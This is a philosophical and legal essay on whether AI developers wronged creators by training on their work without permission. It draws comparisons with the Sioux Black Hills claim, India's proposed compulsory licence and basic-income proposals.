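3. So, if nobody could ask her, she counts as having waived it.

Lambrecht argues that philosophers who think rights exist to protect people's interests needn't accept the third step, even when a waiver would have been good for the person. A right can serve people's interests in general without disappearing each time a breach would benefit its holder. If your neighbour sells your old sofa for twice what you hoped to get, the decision to sell it was still yours to make, even if you're pleased with the money.

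Lambrecht also questions the second step, because people can have moral reasons to refuse something that would benefit them. His example is people who would never have been born without some historical injustice, but who still have good reason not to consent to what it did to its victims. The stakes in music are much lower, but a singer might turn down a generous offer from Suno because she doesn't want to help put session players out of work, so Suno couldn't infer her answer from what the deal would have earned her.

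As with the illustrator, the third step doesn't apply anyway, because Suno could have asked.

### Bargaining after the fact

If a developer asks for permission only after the training, the owner of the work can no longer refuse that use, which also affects the price. Suppose a record company's catalogue is worth 100 million to a developer, and a generator trained on it will cost the record company 40 million in sales. Before the training, the record company can refuse and keep the 40 million, so the two sides would settle on a price between 40 and 100 million.

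Now suppose the developer trains first, and the record company loses the 40 million whether or not it grants a licence. It can sue, with a 30 per cent chance of winning 100 million, and a trial would cost each side 5 million. On average, suing would gain the record company 25 million and cost the developer 35 million. They should therefore settle for between 25 and 35 million, which is less than the record company would have accepted before the training.

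Large damages reverse this. If the record company could win 500 million instead, the range rises to between 145 and 155 million, and the record company does better than if it had sold permission in advance. Universal and Sony may be in this position. At the legal maximum of $150,000 a recording, their second case against Suno could be worth about $9 billion, while investors valued Suno at $5.4 billion in June 2026. A court is very unlikely to award the maximum for every recording, but the threat is useful in negotiations.

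An independent singer who never registered her recording can't make that threat, for the same reasons as the owners of unregistered books. Taking work before licensing it therefore weakens small rights holders much more than large ones. It also harms anyone who would have refused a licence at any price. Universal and Sony can apparently keep their recordings out of Suno's new models, but they can't undo the earlier use that helped to build the company.

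### The head start

Suno released its first music generator in July 2023 and its first licensed models more than three years later. In between, its valuation rose from about $500 million to $5.4 billion. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno has more than two million paying subscribers and that its annual revenue had passed $300 million by February 2026.

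*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can't remove this kind of advantage by cleaning up later. It mainly criticises *machine unlearning*, which changes a trained model's weights to remove the influence of particular works, and filters, which block certain outputs. The paper argues that the developer would still be liable even if these methods worked perfectly and the repaired system behaved exactly like one that never saw the works, because the infringement was complete when the developer copied the works. Similarly, a thief who returns stolen property has still committed theft, though he may get a lighter punishment.

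This conclusion depends on the paper's assumption that unlicensed training infringes copyright, which Judge Alsup rejected in the Anthropic case. But the moral version requires only that the developer wronged someone by using the work without asking. If it did, changing the model afterwards doesn't alter that.

Deleting the source files would also leave the developer with most of what it gained, as it would have at Everalbum. Utsunomiya and colleagues go further and say that the weights can count as a copy if someone could recover the works from them. That is plausible when a developer adds a filter and leaves the weights unchanged, but harder to accept when perfect unlearning has removed every trace of a work from the model.

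The paper recommends that developers save copies of a model throughout its training. If some material turns out to have lacked permission, the developer can then retrain from the last copy made without it. Developers should also keep records of what went into a model that outsiders can check. The paper proposes that governments set up central bodies to sell licences on standard terms, and adopt a rule that treats a rights holder's silence as refusal. It also argues that courts may need to take away the gains from unlawful training, including the model itself, as happened to Everalbum.

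Suno says it has gone further than unlearning by withdrawing its old models and starting again, but it keeps some of its head start. Suno makes two versions of each song a user requests and records which one the user prefers. Over three years, users of the old models made an enormous number of these comparisons, and Suno used what it learned from them to develop v6. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that much of what improves the models is "actually not the data it is trained on". If he is right, v6 could have benefited considerably from Universal's recordings without processing any of them.

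Universal and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train its new model, v6, on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026). Suno denies this and says it used licensed material, its users' creations and its own work, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026). But Suno told Music Business Worldwide that its user data consisted of preferences, not audio that users had uploaded. If "creations" includes songs that the old models generated, v6 could have picked up some of what those models learned from the original recordings.

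In a growing business, a one-year head start can bring in far more than the first year's earnings. Suppose a generator earns 10 million in its first year, 60 million in its second and 300 million in its third. If asking for permission would have delayed it by a year, it would have earned nothing in the first year, 10 million in the second and 60 million in the third. The head start has therefore brought in an extra 300 million over the three years.

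Utsunomiya and colleagues cite an American trade secrets case in which a court approved an order against a company to cancel its head start. For a music generator, a similar order might require a gap between withdrawing the old models and selling the new ones. Suno planned to do both on the same day, which left no gap. A gap would also help any competitor that had asked for licences first and lost customers while it waited, whereas Suno's payments to Warner do not.

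### The case for settling

The strongest reply to all this is that people may settle their own claims. If a right leaves the decision with its holder, the holder can take the money and end the dispute. Forbidding Warner to do so would override its choice too. Utsunomiya and colleagues don't really argue otherwise, since they criticise repairs that developers make without the victims' agreement.

Settling may also be better for creators than refusing. Suppose Suno's new models cost a guitarist 2,000 a year in lost work, whether or not her recordings are in them. A licence that pays her 300 reduces her loss to 1,700. If she refuses, she gives up the 300 with little effect on Suno. Some musicians expect to gain much more. The singer Ali Gatie, who already lets fans remix his songs on Suno, told Axios that this could be "a great benefit for artists" if there is a way to make money from it. Warner's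 settlement also restricted what users can do with generated songs, which an award of damages alone wouldn't have done.

This is a good reason for the guitarist to sign, but it doesn't show that the terms are fair. If a thief offers to sell your bicycle back at half price, you may be better off accepting, but only because he has the bicycle. Similarly, refusing is so unattractive to the guitarist partly because of Suno's models. It would be fairer to compare the terms with what she could have asked for before the training, plus something for Suno's decision to train on her work without her permission. In the record company example, a settlement of 30 million is below the lowest price the company would have accepted in advance, while 150 million is above the highest price the developer would have paid.

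Nobody outside the negotiations can apply this test to Warner's deal, because the companies have kept the sums secret. The union says the musicians don't even know which of their recordings Warner licensed.

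## The Black Hills: land taken, payment refused, circumstances changed

A guitarist may take Suno's money because refusing it would gain her almost nothing. But the Sioux, a group of Lakota, Dakota and Nakota peoples who call themselves the Oceti Sakowin, won over $100 million for the Black Hills of South Dakota in 1980 and have refused the money ever since, although many of them are very poor. Other people have also built their lives around the land the government took, and a similar problem may soon arise in disputes over AI.

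### The treaty and the taking

*United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), a U.S. Supreme Court opinion available on FindLaw, recounts the history. After a war with the Sioux leader Red Cloud, the United States signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie in 1868. The treaty set aside about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. They could give up land only if three quarters of their adult men signed an agreement.

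In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Hills, and prospectors followed. The army was supposed to keep them out, but in November 1875 President Grant secretly decided it should stop resisting them. Earlier that year, a government commission had offered the Sioux $6 million for the Hills, or $400,000 a year in rent. The Sioux leaders knew about the minerals and refused to sell for less than $70 million.

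The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876. But the army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, which left them dependent on government food. In August, Congress voted to stop paying for the food unless the Sioux gave up the Hills. A second commission then arrived with an agreement already written. Only 10 per cent of the adult men signed it, but Congress made it law in February 1877.

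The Sioux couldn't sue until Congress passed a special law in 1920. They lost in 1942 and again in 1954, and then got the case reopened because their former lawyers had presented it badly. William Alsup, later the judge in the Anthropic case, was one of the lawyers on the government's brief when the case reached the Supreme Court.

The Court had to decide whether Congress had taken the land, in which case the Constitution required fair payment, or had managed it on the Sioux's behalf. The test was whether Congress had tried in good faith to give them the land's full value. Congress had promised them food until they could support themselves, but no member had suggested that the food was worth as much as the Hills. The government pointed out that it had eventually spent at least $43 million on food, far more than the land was worth in 1877. The Court agreed with the lower court that the test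 depended on how Congress had viewed its obligation when it took the land. By the same reasoning, benefits that people received years later don't show that a developer treated them fairly when it took their work.

### What the award paid for

The courts valued the Hills at $17.1 million as of 1877 and added simple interest at 5 per cent a year. Over the 103 years to 1980, the interest comes to about $88 million (17.1 × 0.05 × 103), for a total of about $105 million. The Sioux were awarded interest only because the Court found a constitutional taking. The award would have been about $17.5 million for the government's dishonourable dealing alone.

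The result depends heavily on the starting price and the kind of interest:

| Price in 1877 | With simple interest to 1980 | With compound interest to 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million (the government's offer) | $37 million | $913 million |
| $17.1 million (the courts' valuation) | $105 million | $2.6 billion |
| $70 million (the Sioux's lowest price) | $431 million | $10.7 billion |

The courts valued the land at a market price, roughly what a willing seller would have accepted, but the Sioux weren't willing to sell. The Supreme Court didn't question Congress's power to override the treaty, which it had recognised in an earlier case, so it treated the wrong as a failure to pay. If the wrong was also a failure to get the consent of three quarters of the men, paying the market price a century late doesn't remedy that failure.

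### Why the Sioux refused

The Interior Department has kept the award invested since the Sioux refused it. The Christian Science Monitor's *When $1 billion isn't enough* puts the fund at over $1 billion, and some estimates approach $2 billion. The exact balance is secret. *Black Hills still not for sale, Oglala Sioux Tribe rejects FOIA request* (Nauman, 2025) reports that CNN asked the department for the figure and that the Oglala, one of the Sioux tribes, objected. They said publishing it would weaken the tribes in business negotiations and help individual members press for payouts.

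PBS NewsHour's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011) reports several reasons for the refusal. The tribes say the land was never for sale and that taking the money would amount to selling it. Many Sioux regard the Hills as sacred. Leaders also said the award was a fraction of the value of the gold, other minerals and timber others had extracted. Divided among the members of nine tribes, they said, the money would soon be gone. Theresa Two Bulls, a former Oglala president, feared that accepting it would end the government's treaty obligations.

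These reasons differ in kind. A larger award might satisfy someone who thinks $105 million was too little for the gold, but not someone who thinks nobody may sell the Hills. Not all Sioux agree, and PBS NewsHour reported that some members would take the money. Still, refusing the money is stronger evidence than an interview answer because it is expensive. Unemployment on the Oglala's Pine Ridge Reservation was above 80 per cent at the time of that report.

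Edward Charging Elk, a member of the Rosebud tribe, proposed that the government return 1.3 million acres, relabel the fund as back rent and pay about $7 million a year in future rent. His proposal suggests that what the money is for matters as well as the amount. Unlike a purchase, which ends the seller's ownership, rent acknowledges that the land belongs to someone else. The plan also returns land, so it doesn't show that the new label alone would have been enough.

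The tribes' leaders have not asked residents to leave. Perez (2026), in *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*, reports that all nine tribes in the state have voted to support drafting a bill to return federal land in the Hills. Native News Online puts the area at roughly 1.2 million acres. The proposal leaves out private land and would not settle the treaty claims, according to NDN Collective's *All Nine South Dakota Tribes Pass Resolutions Supporting Developing Legislation*. The tribes have already gained a much smaller role. Bull (2026) reports that they signed an agreement with the U.S. Forest Service in March 2026 to look after more than 13,000 acres together.

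### Waldron's water hole

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that we can repair old injustices by working out what would have happened without them. In "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992), he argues that missing evidence isn't the only problem. Left alone, the Sioux might have kept the Hills, leased them to miners or sold them in 1890. Even if a historian could predict their choice, it isn't clear why the prediction should bind anybody. People's choices about their property have authority because they actually made them, which isn't true of a predicted choice.

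The table shows how much can depend on such guesses. Using compound interest, for example, means assuming that the Sioux would have saved and reinvested every dollar for a century. But Waldron's doubt applies equally to claims that the Sioux would eventually have lost the Hills anyway, or that an author would have sold a licence.

In his better-known argument, Waldron accepts that an injustice took place and asks whether it is still one. In his example, several groups live on a dry plain, each with its own water hole and plenty of water. Out of greed, one group forces its neighbours to share theirs, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up every water hole except that one. The intruders now need the water to live, and justice would require the owners to share it even if nobody had ever intruded. The intruders' use of the water hole has become just, though they did nothing to deserve it. Waldron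 says that circumstances have *superseded* the injustice.

He applies the same reasoning to land. As Lambrecht explains the argument, settlers wrongfully seize land, and after several generations their descendants depend on it and see it as part of their family identity. Expelling them would be a new injustice, so the original owners can no longer reclaim the land.

Waldron denies that this rewards thieves who hold on for long enough. He argues that the holding becomes just because of a change that would have obliged the owners to share even if nobody had wronged them, not because time has passed. The intruders gain nothing by intruding, because the drought would have entitled them to the water anyway.

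By that test, changed circumstances have probably not superseded the whole Sioux claim. A family in Rapid City, beside the Hills, has a strong reason to keep its house, but nobody lives in most of the national forest. Changes in need can also strengthen an old claim, and the Sioux are among the poorest people in the country. If the drought had hit the original owners hardest, there would be little reason to let the intruders keep most of the water.

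Other philosophers give more weight to the people who live on the land now. According to Truccone (2024), in *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, Daniel Loewe argues that the legitimate expectations of present citizens should take precedence over historical claims to territory. This argument protects the family in Rapid City. A mining company's expectations about federal land are less clearly legitimate, because the tribes have publicly claimed the Hills for more than a century.

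### What remains after supersession

Caleb Harrison argues in "Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution" (2021) that even if the Sioux can't have some of the land back, the government could still owe them reparation for it. Restitution means returning the land itself, while reparation can include paying for its use, apologising and restoring the victims' self-government. The needs of present residents may rule out restitution but not reparation, just as a thief who destroys your bicycle can't return it but still owes you money and an apology.

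Lambrecht accepts the distinction but thinks Harrison bases it on the wrong model, the injury-based one, on which someone has a claim only if the wrong left her worse off. For old wrongs, this model leads to the *non-identity problem*, which Derek Parfit made famous. If the United States had kept the treaty, people would have lived in different places and married different partners, and a Lakota woman born in 1990 would almost certainly never have existed. So the taking didn't leave her or anyone else alive today worse off, as long as their lives are worth living. On the injury-based model, then, the living have no claim even to reparation for what happened in 1877.

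The wrong-based model avoids this problem, but it works only if an act in 1877 can wrong someone born in 1990. Lambrecht describes two arguments that it can, without endorsing either. Rahul Kumar argues that slavery wronged Black Americans as a type, including those not yet born, by giving them all an inferior public status. Douglas Sanderson argues that colonial governments violated Indigenous peoples' right to develop their own political institutions, and still do. Sanderson's argument seems to fit the Hills well, because the Sioux still can't decide what happens there.

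Once there is a claim, Lambrecht can use Harrison's distinction. Where the owners can't have the land back, the wrongdoer can still compensate them and restore their power to run their own affairs elsewhere. On this view, supersession limits the remedy but doesn't cancel the claim.

This seems right, but it leaves the amount open. Lambrecht mentions several ways to set it, such as restoring the means that the wrong interfered with or treating continuing losses as part of the wrong, but doesn't choose between them. Supersession could also reduce the amount sharply. Suppose the intruders used the water hole unjustly for 20 years before the drought, and a fair charge was 100 a year. They owe 2,000 for those years. Once the drought entitles them to the water, they still owe the 2,000 but may owe nothing more.

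Lambrecht also restricts the argument to individuals and sets aside the claims of nations. For the Sioux, a national claim may be simpler, because the tribes that made the treaty still exist. Truccone notes that David Heyd doubts that appealing to groups solves the non-identity problem. But a bank keeps its claim to an old debt even after everyone who worked there when it made the loan has died, and a treaty seems at least as durable as a loan.

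### Repairing present conditions

Catherine Lu, in *Justice and Reconciliation in World Politics* (2017), and Alasia Nuti, in *Injustice and the Reproduction of History* (2019), argue that repair should aim mainly at unjust structures, meaning the laws, institutions and distributions that past injustice produced and that still disadvantage people. On their view, everyone in the society shares a duty to change these structures because they are unjust now, so nobody has to prove what one act in 1877 did to one person today. According to Lambrecht, Nuti thinks that redress for separate past wrongs can be redundant and may distract from changing these structures.

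For Pine Ridge, the structural view might recommend clinics, jobs and more political power, which could improve people's lives more than a formal apology would. But these measures might have nothing to do with the Hills. A poor county that never had a treaty could claim the same clinics, and the government could provide them without admitting that it broke its word. Lambrecht therefore thinks structural repair is necessary but not enough, since victims often want the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong.

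Lambrecht (2024), in *On the necessity of a pluralist theory of reparations for historical injustice*, offers an argument that supports the structural side. People usually want reparations to redress the past wrong and to reflect the whole injustice. No theory with a single basis can do both, because living people are victims of only part of the injustice. Nobody alive today had to choose in 1876 between signing away the Hills and losing their food. Redress for the wrongs that living Sioux have suffered will leave that out, so a full response needs more than one basis. The tribes' proposed bill combines several aims, as its supporters want clean water and jobs as well as the land.

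### An AI model that people rely on

Suppose a court finds that a developer wronged a million authors by training a model on their books. By then, 50 million people use the model, including a blind man who relies on it to read his post and a clinic that uses it to translate for patients. Neither took anything. If the court shut the model down overnight, the man might miss a letter about an operation, and it would be unfair to make him suffer for the developer's wrong. Harrison's distinction helps here, because immediate withdrawal may be unjust to the users while the developer still owes the authors payment and an acknowledgement.

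Reliance isn't always a good reason to keep a model, though. Someone who innocently buys a stolen bicycle generally has to give it back, even if she rides it to work. The intruders in Waldron's example had a strong claim because they would otherwise have died of thirst. Most users of an AI model could switch to another one, some in an afternoon and others, like the clinic, after months of testing. Developers also retire models for commercial reasons, as Suno did. If users can cope with that given enough notice, they can usually cope with a court order that gives the same notice. So reliance is usually a reason to delay a deletion like the one Everalbum faced, and only occasionally a reason to rule it out.

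Supersession could apply to AI even though the wrong is so recent. Lambrecht says that supersession seems to require a great deal of time, and no AI model has been part of a family's identity for generations. But a drought can dry up water holes in a single summer. If a model became the only way to detect a deadly disease early, then within a year or two of its release its users could need it as urgently as people need water in a drought.

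Waldron's reply about thieves gives a better test: whether the users would have been entitled to the authors' work even if the developer had never taken it. Users of a model that drafts advertisements surely would not have been. For a model that detects the disease, a government could perhaps have required authors to license their books at a fair price. Even then the authors would have been paid, so the developer owes them at least that price.

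It also matters who created the need. Nobody caused Waldron's drought. But suppose the intruders had let their own water holes silt up because their neighbours' were more convenient. Their children would still need to drink, and it would be cruel to turn them away. But the adults could hardly use the children's thirst as a reason not to pay, and they ought to start digging out their own water holes. A developer that signs up millions of users before the courts can rule is in much the same position as those adults.

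A court could protect the users without rewarding the developer. Suppose the model makes a profit of 20 million a month, and a replacement trained on permitted material would take 18 months to build. The court could let the old model run for those 18 months and give the profits to the authors. They would receive 360 million, or 360 for each author, on top of whatever the developer owed for earlier use. The blind man could go on reading his post, and the developer would have good reason to finish the replacement quickly. If the developer could keep the profits, it would gain by attracting as many users as possible before the ruling and then delaying the replacement.

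In other ways, the authors' position is simpler than the Sioux's. Most of the authors are alive, and the company that copied their books still exists. The non-identity problem doesn't arise, because nobody has to explain how an act can wrong people not yet born. The company may even have a list of the files it copied. It would therefore be odd to use an argument about the descendants of settlers to excuse the people who copied the books.

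Withdrawing a model also differs from returning land because an author still has her book, whereas two families can't both have the same house to themselves. That makes a delay easier to justify. The developer can also leave her book out of the next model while people go on using the present one, an option the government doesn't have with land. The new model might still benefit from what the developer learned from the old one, as Universal and Sony say of Suno's new model. But for an author who, like the Sioux, wouldn't sell at any price, leaving her book out comes much closer to returning what the developer took than paying a fee into an account she will never touch.

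## A licence fee for creators or an income for everyone: who owes what to whom

The Indian government has considered a scheme that would let AI developers train on an author's book even if she objected. She could only collect a fee or leave it unclaimed. Other people propose paying authors no fee for AI training and instead giving everyone an income funded by taxes, whatever AI companies had done with anyone's work.

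### India's compulsory licence

A *compulsory licence* is a permission that the law gives on the owner's behalf in return for payment. The Indian plan comes from DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade. Technology companies had asked the department's committee for an exception that would let them train without paying, and some of them would have let owners opt out. Publishers and other content businesses wanted voluntary licences. The committee proposed this instead:

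| Question | The committee's answer |
|---|---|
| Who may train? | Any developer, on any protected work it can lawfully access |
| Who may refuse? | No owner |
| Who pays? | Developers that earn money from AI systems trained on protected works |
| On what base? | A percentage of worldwide gross revenue |
| Who sets the rate? | A government-appointed committee, whose rates the courts can review |
| Who collects? | A non-profit body of copyright societies, one for each class of work |
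| Who receives? | Owners who register their works for the purpose |

The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) notes that developers would owe nothing until they commercialised a product. If the fee were 2 per cent of revenue, a developer that earned 500 million and spent 700 million would owe 10 million despite its loss, whereas Edwards had to share only the net profits of his cave tours.

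The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from an Indian law school, objects that revenue has no rational connection with the harm to creators. That is true, but rent isn't based on harm to the landlord either. Revenue is also a poor measure of use, which is a more serious problem. At a single rate, a developer that relied mainly on old books and added a few recent ones would owe the same share of revenue as one that relied mainly on new novels.

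The committee's reasons for removing the right to refuse are mostly practical. According to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, the committee thought that individual negotiations would cost too much, and that access to everything would help start-ups and reduce bias in the models. The economist Michael Rushton suggests a similar licence in *AI and artists and rights* (2025) and compares it with the rule for cover versions. Anyone can record Neil Young's "Out on the Weekend" without negotiating with him, as long as he gets royalties.

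The plan would replace a *property rule*, under which nobody may use a thing until its owner agrees, with a *liability rule*, under which anyone who pays a price set by somebody else may use it. A fair rate would satisfy artists who want permission only as a way to get paid, but those who want control would lose it for good. On Goetze's view, developers would still be using people's labour without their consent, even though the law would now allow it.

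Most people accept that a government may sometimes buy a house from an owner who refuses to sell, for example because a railway has to run through it. But a developer can nearly always do without any particular book. Meta argued that one book made almost no difference to its models. If that is right, developers would lose almost nothing by letting one author refuse. The Cyril Shroff Centre suggests adding an opt-out to the paid licence. It expects fewer owners to opt out than under a rule that paid them nothing, because they would be giving up royalties.

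Even creators who want only money have reason to worry about compulsory licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the Indian government that such licences severely devalue works. The think tank Takshashila Institution's comment on the plan, *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), warns that the royalties may never reach creators. It cites an Indian labour welfare fund in which 52 billion rupees had gone unspent.

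The plan is hardest to defend on past training. Developers would owe royalties for systems they had already trained and get a licence for that training in return. But the requirement of lawful access would apply only to future training, so the Cyril Shroff Centre fears that a developer that used pirated books would get a "clean chit". The working paper leaves earlier piracy to the courts, but the centre doubts that courts could still find infringement once the law had licensed the use. In effect, the state would give up claims that belong to authors, which Warner could not do for its session drummers. The centre adds that this would suggest "legal violations may be absolved by the legislature if enough people do it".

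None of this is law yet. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had still not prepared one. In July, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI a temporary order against OpenAI. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the judge provisionally found OpenAI's training to be fair dealing, an Indian exception to copyright. The judge also thought nobody could afford to develop a language model if training required licences from many sources.

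A single compulsory licence would largely meet that concern. But if training is already lawful, developers don't need the permission the fee would buy. The fee would then be more like a tax on AI companies, and India would have to explain why only creators should receive the proceeds.

### Paying for the past without a licence

Some European politicians want developers to pay for past training without getting a blanket licence in return. *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (Jensen, 2026) describes a text that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee adopted in January 2026. The committee asked the European Commission to examine whether developers could pay for past use, rejected a flat-rate global licence, and called for tools that would let owners keep their work out of AI systems. Axel Voss, who drafted the text, had also proposed that developers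 of general-purpose models start paying immediately, until the law changes. Jensen, writing for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation, recommends payments based on an independent valuation where nobody can get access to the data. None of these recommendations obliges developers to pay.

A charge for past use resembles the back rent that Charging Elk proposed for the Black Hills. The developer pays for the work it has already used, and the owner can still refuse future use. This won't satisfy everyone, since Jensen reports that most European writers, journalists and translators still strictly oppose the use of their work because they don't want to support a system that companies developed to replace them.

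### Goldstein and Salib's alternative

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think developers should not have to pay at all to train on copyrighted work. *Copyright Should Not Protect Artists From Artificial Intelligence* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) starts from the theory that copyright exists to encourage people to create. The monopoly it gives authors keeps some readers away from books that cost almost nothing to copy, so it is worth having only if it leads people to create more. By that standard, developers should pay for training only if the payments would produce more new ideas in the long run.

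Goldstein and Salib don't expect they would. If Claude writes bad poetry, people will keep buying poems from poets, who need no protection. If it writes good poetry at about a cent a poem, society no longer needs to give poets a monopoly to get poetry. They allow for an exception if AI can imitate any style but can't invent one. People would then need a reason to keep inventing styles, but AI companies could hire them to do so, as they already pay people to produce training data.

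This argument leaves out work that is worse than a professional's but good enough for the price. A client may prefer a passable picture for 1 to a much better one for 500. An illustrator then loses jobs to a generator that can't do what she does, and fewer people learn to draw as well as she can. But a licence fee of 50 wouldn't keep her in the profession, so this omission does little to support a small fee.

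Their other main argument concerns people who lose their jobs. They want to help these people, but they think copyright is a bad way to do it:

- It is arbitrary. Chatbots are replacing customer service workers too, and those workers have no copyright to enforce.
- It puts the cost on AI companies, which slows AI development. Goldstein and Salib accept that this might make AI safer, but everyone would also wait longer for a cure for cancer.
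- It makes ideas more expensive to use, although any number of people can use an idea without using it up.

They would prefer a *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone, or something like it, funded by general taxes. They describe it as a payment to all workers affected by automation, which is narrower. An advantage of paying everyone is that no official has to decide whether someone lost her job to a chatbot or a recession.

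They also answer the complaint that it is unfair for companies to get rich from creators' work without paying them. Anthropic couldn't have trained its models without janitors, or without the parents who brought up its engineers, and nobody thinks they can claim a share of the profits. Copyright itself allows this kind of unfairness. The Velvet Underground, whose own albums sold badly, influenced David Bowie and Nirvana but earned no royalties from their records.

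### Three people under both schemes

A best-selling author earns 500,000 a year and has lost nothing to AI. An illustrator's income has fallen from 40,000 to 25,000. A call-centre worker earned 20,000 until a chatbot replaced him, and now earns nothing.

Suppose AI developers have a total revenue of 10 billion a year and pay 2 per cent of it under a scheme like India's. If four million creators register and split the resulting 200 million equally, each gets 50. The Indian paper also suggests dividing the money by the assessed value of people's work, using evidence such as awards, citations and website traffic. Suppose that gives the author 400 times the average share and the illustrator a fifth of the average.

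Suppose a basic income gives every adult 6,000 a year. If the average income is 30,000, an extra tax of 20 per cent on all income pays for it.

| Gain or loss per year | Best-selling author | Illustrator | Call-centre worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income lost to AI | 0 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Licence, equal shares | +50 | +50 | 0 |
| Licence, shares by assessed value | +20,000 | +10 | 0 |
| Basic income, after the extra tax | −94,000 | +1,000 | +6,000 |

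The licence does almost nothing to help people who have lost work, and dividing the money by assessed value makes it even less helpful. It is easier to defend as a price for using people's work, since a fee doesn't depend on need. But awards and website traffic indicate what the public thinks of a book, and the Cyril Shroff Centre points out that the book's value for training may be quite different.

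The call-centre worker might get something from the licence after all. Copyright covers ordinary photographs, and the centre notes that claimants would not have to show that a developer had used their work. If he registered his holiday pictures, he would get the same 50 as the illustrator under equal shares. If so many people did this that there were 40 million claimants, each would get 5.

The basic income does more than the licence fee for both people who lost work, but it replaces only 30 per cent of his loss and a fifteenth of hers. Developers couldn't replace the losses either. Paying 15,000 to each of the four million creators would take 60 billion, six times the developers' entire revenue. Goldstein and Salib are therefore right that making AI companies cover the cost of automation would seriously harm them. A 2 per cent fee would harm them much less, and a country could have it alongside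 a basic income. If creators shared the fee equally, the illustrator would get 1,050 from the two combined.

### The welfare cheque

Rushton sums up Goldstein and Salib's proposal as "Thanks for letting us use your book, here's a welfare cheque." He agrees that copyright isn't a welfare scheme for artists, but adds that it isn't one for big technology firms either. He sees the dispute as one over how to divide the returns from a new technology, like earlier disputes over who should profit when cable channels repeated old television shows. He thinks artists can get a share without anyone giving up AI.

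His joke also shows why a basic income can't repair a wrong. The author would receive the same 6,000 if no company had ever used her books, so paying her doesn't acknowledge that one did. The money also comes from the wrong people. If a developer wronged the illustrator, the developer owes her redress, not a nurse who pays income tax. In the example, the illustrator pays 5,000 towards her own 6,000.

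Goldstein and Salib can reply that there is nothing to repair, because training breached nobody's rights. American courts had never before had to decide whether a company may train a huge language model on all the text it can find, so neither creators nor Anthropic had a legal basis for relying on a rule in their favour. But the lack of a settled legal rule doesn't show that nobody did wrong, since people had good reason to complain about stalkers long before stalking was illegal.

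The comparison with janitors doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic's janitors agreed to the work and got paid. If the company had made them clean for nothing, they would have a strong claim against it, however little their work had added to its profits. Goldstein and Salib's examples do show that helping someone get rich doesn't by itself create a claim. Whether creators have one depends on whether they had a right to be asked, and Goetze and Shoemaker disagree about that. Even Goldstein and Salib think people must pay for the copies they read, so their argument does little to excuse downloading pirated books.

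### A dividend instead of welfare

In *Collective ownership of AI*, the Swedish political theorist Furendal (2024) gives a reason to pay the call-centre worker regardless of pity or need. Furendal thinks licences can deal with artists like Rutkowski, but that much of the data behind AI is different. It includes forum posts and records of what people do online, and one person's share is worth practically nothing. Much of it comes from people who accepted a website's terms before they had heard of training data. For example, programmers began answering each other's questions on Stack Overflow in 2008, long before the site sold AI developers access to the answers.

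Furendal suggests treating all this material as a *digital commons*, like the pasture a village once shared. When landowners fenced off such pasture, the other villagers lost something that had partly belonged to them. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that private landowners therefore owed everyone a sum of money when they turned 21. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs similarly describes the taxes that fund a basic income as fees that producers pay for using what everyone has inherited. If AI companies have fenced off a digital commons, the call-centre worker can claim a dividend as one of its owners, even if he never wrote anything.

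An income for everyone could be paid through a citizens' fund, with companies giving the fund part of their profits in the form of shares. Suppose the developers in the example pay out 2 billion a year in dividends. If the fund owns a tenth of their shares and there are 50 million adults, each adult gets 4 a year. AI profits would have to grow enormously before these payments came close to a basic income.

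The comparison with land has the same weakness as the comparison with Edwards's cave, because a company that copies the web leaves it there for everyone else. Furendal considers the objection that data is more like a stream, which still flows after someone builds a power station on it. He replies that the first companies got the data when it was uniquely cheap and rich. AI-written pages now fill the web, and models trained on them may get worse. AI also takes income from the news sites that paid people to write good articles.

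The prediction about worse models looks weaker than it did in 2024, because AI has improved a great deal since. The point about news sites is stronger, because AI that leaves existing articles available but reduces the supply of new ones still takes something from the people who rely on them. Another problem is that people all over the world contributed to the commons, but an American citizens' fund would pay nothing to a Kenyan whose posts helped to train an American model.

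Furendal's claim depends less than the illustrator's on how a company obtained the work it trained on. A company that had licensed every picture would still have drawn on techniques and stories that earlier generations left to everyone. Furendal also accepts that the argument shows only that companies should share the value they create, which they could do through taxes. He finds the case for public ownership most persuasive where AI companies become powerful enough to threaten democratic institutions.

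### Innocent people who benefit

Taxpayers may have a duty to contribute even if they wronged nobody. The philosopher Janna Thompson describes a basic assumption about repair, the *Exclusion Principle*, that only victims can claim it and only wrongdoers owe it. Butt (2024), in *Contemporary Rights and Duties of Apology for Historic Injustice*, discusses an exception he has defended elsewhere, the *Beneficiary Pays Principle*. Under this principle, innocent people can owe compensation because they benefited from somebody else's wrong, even if they never chose to benefit. For example, if a burglar drops your ring through a neighbour's letterbox, the neighbour has done nothing wrong but still can't keep it.

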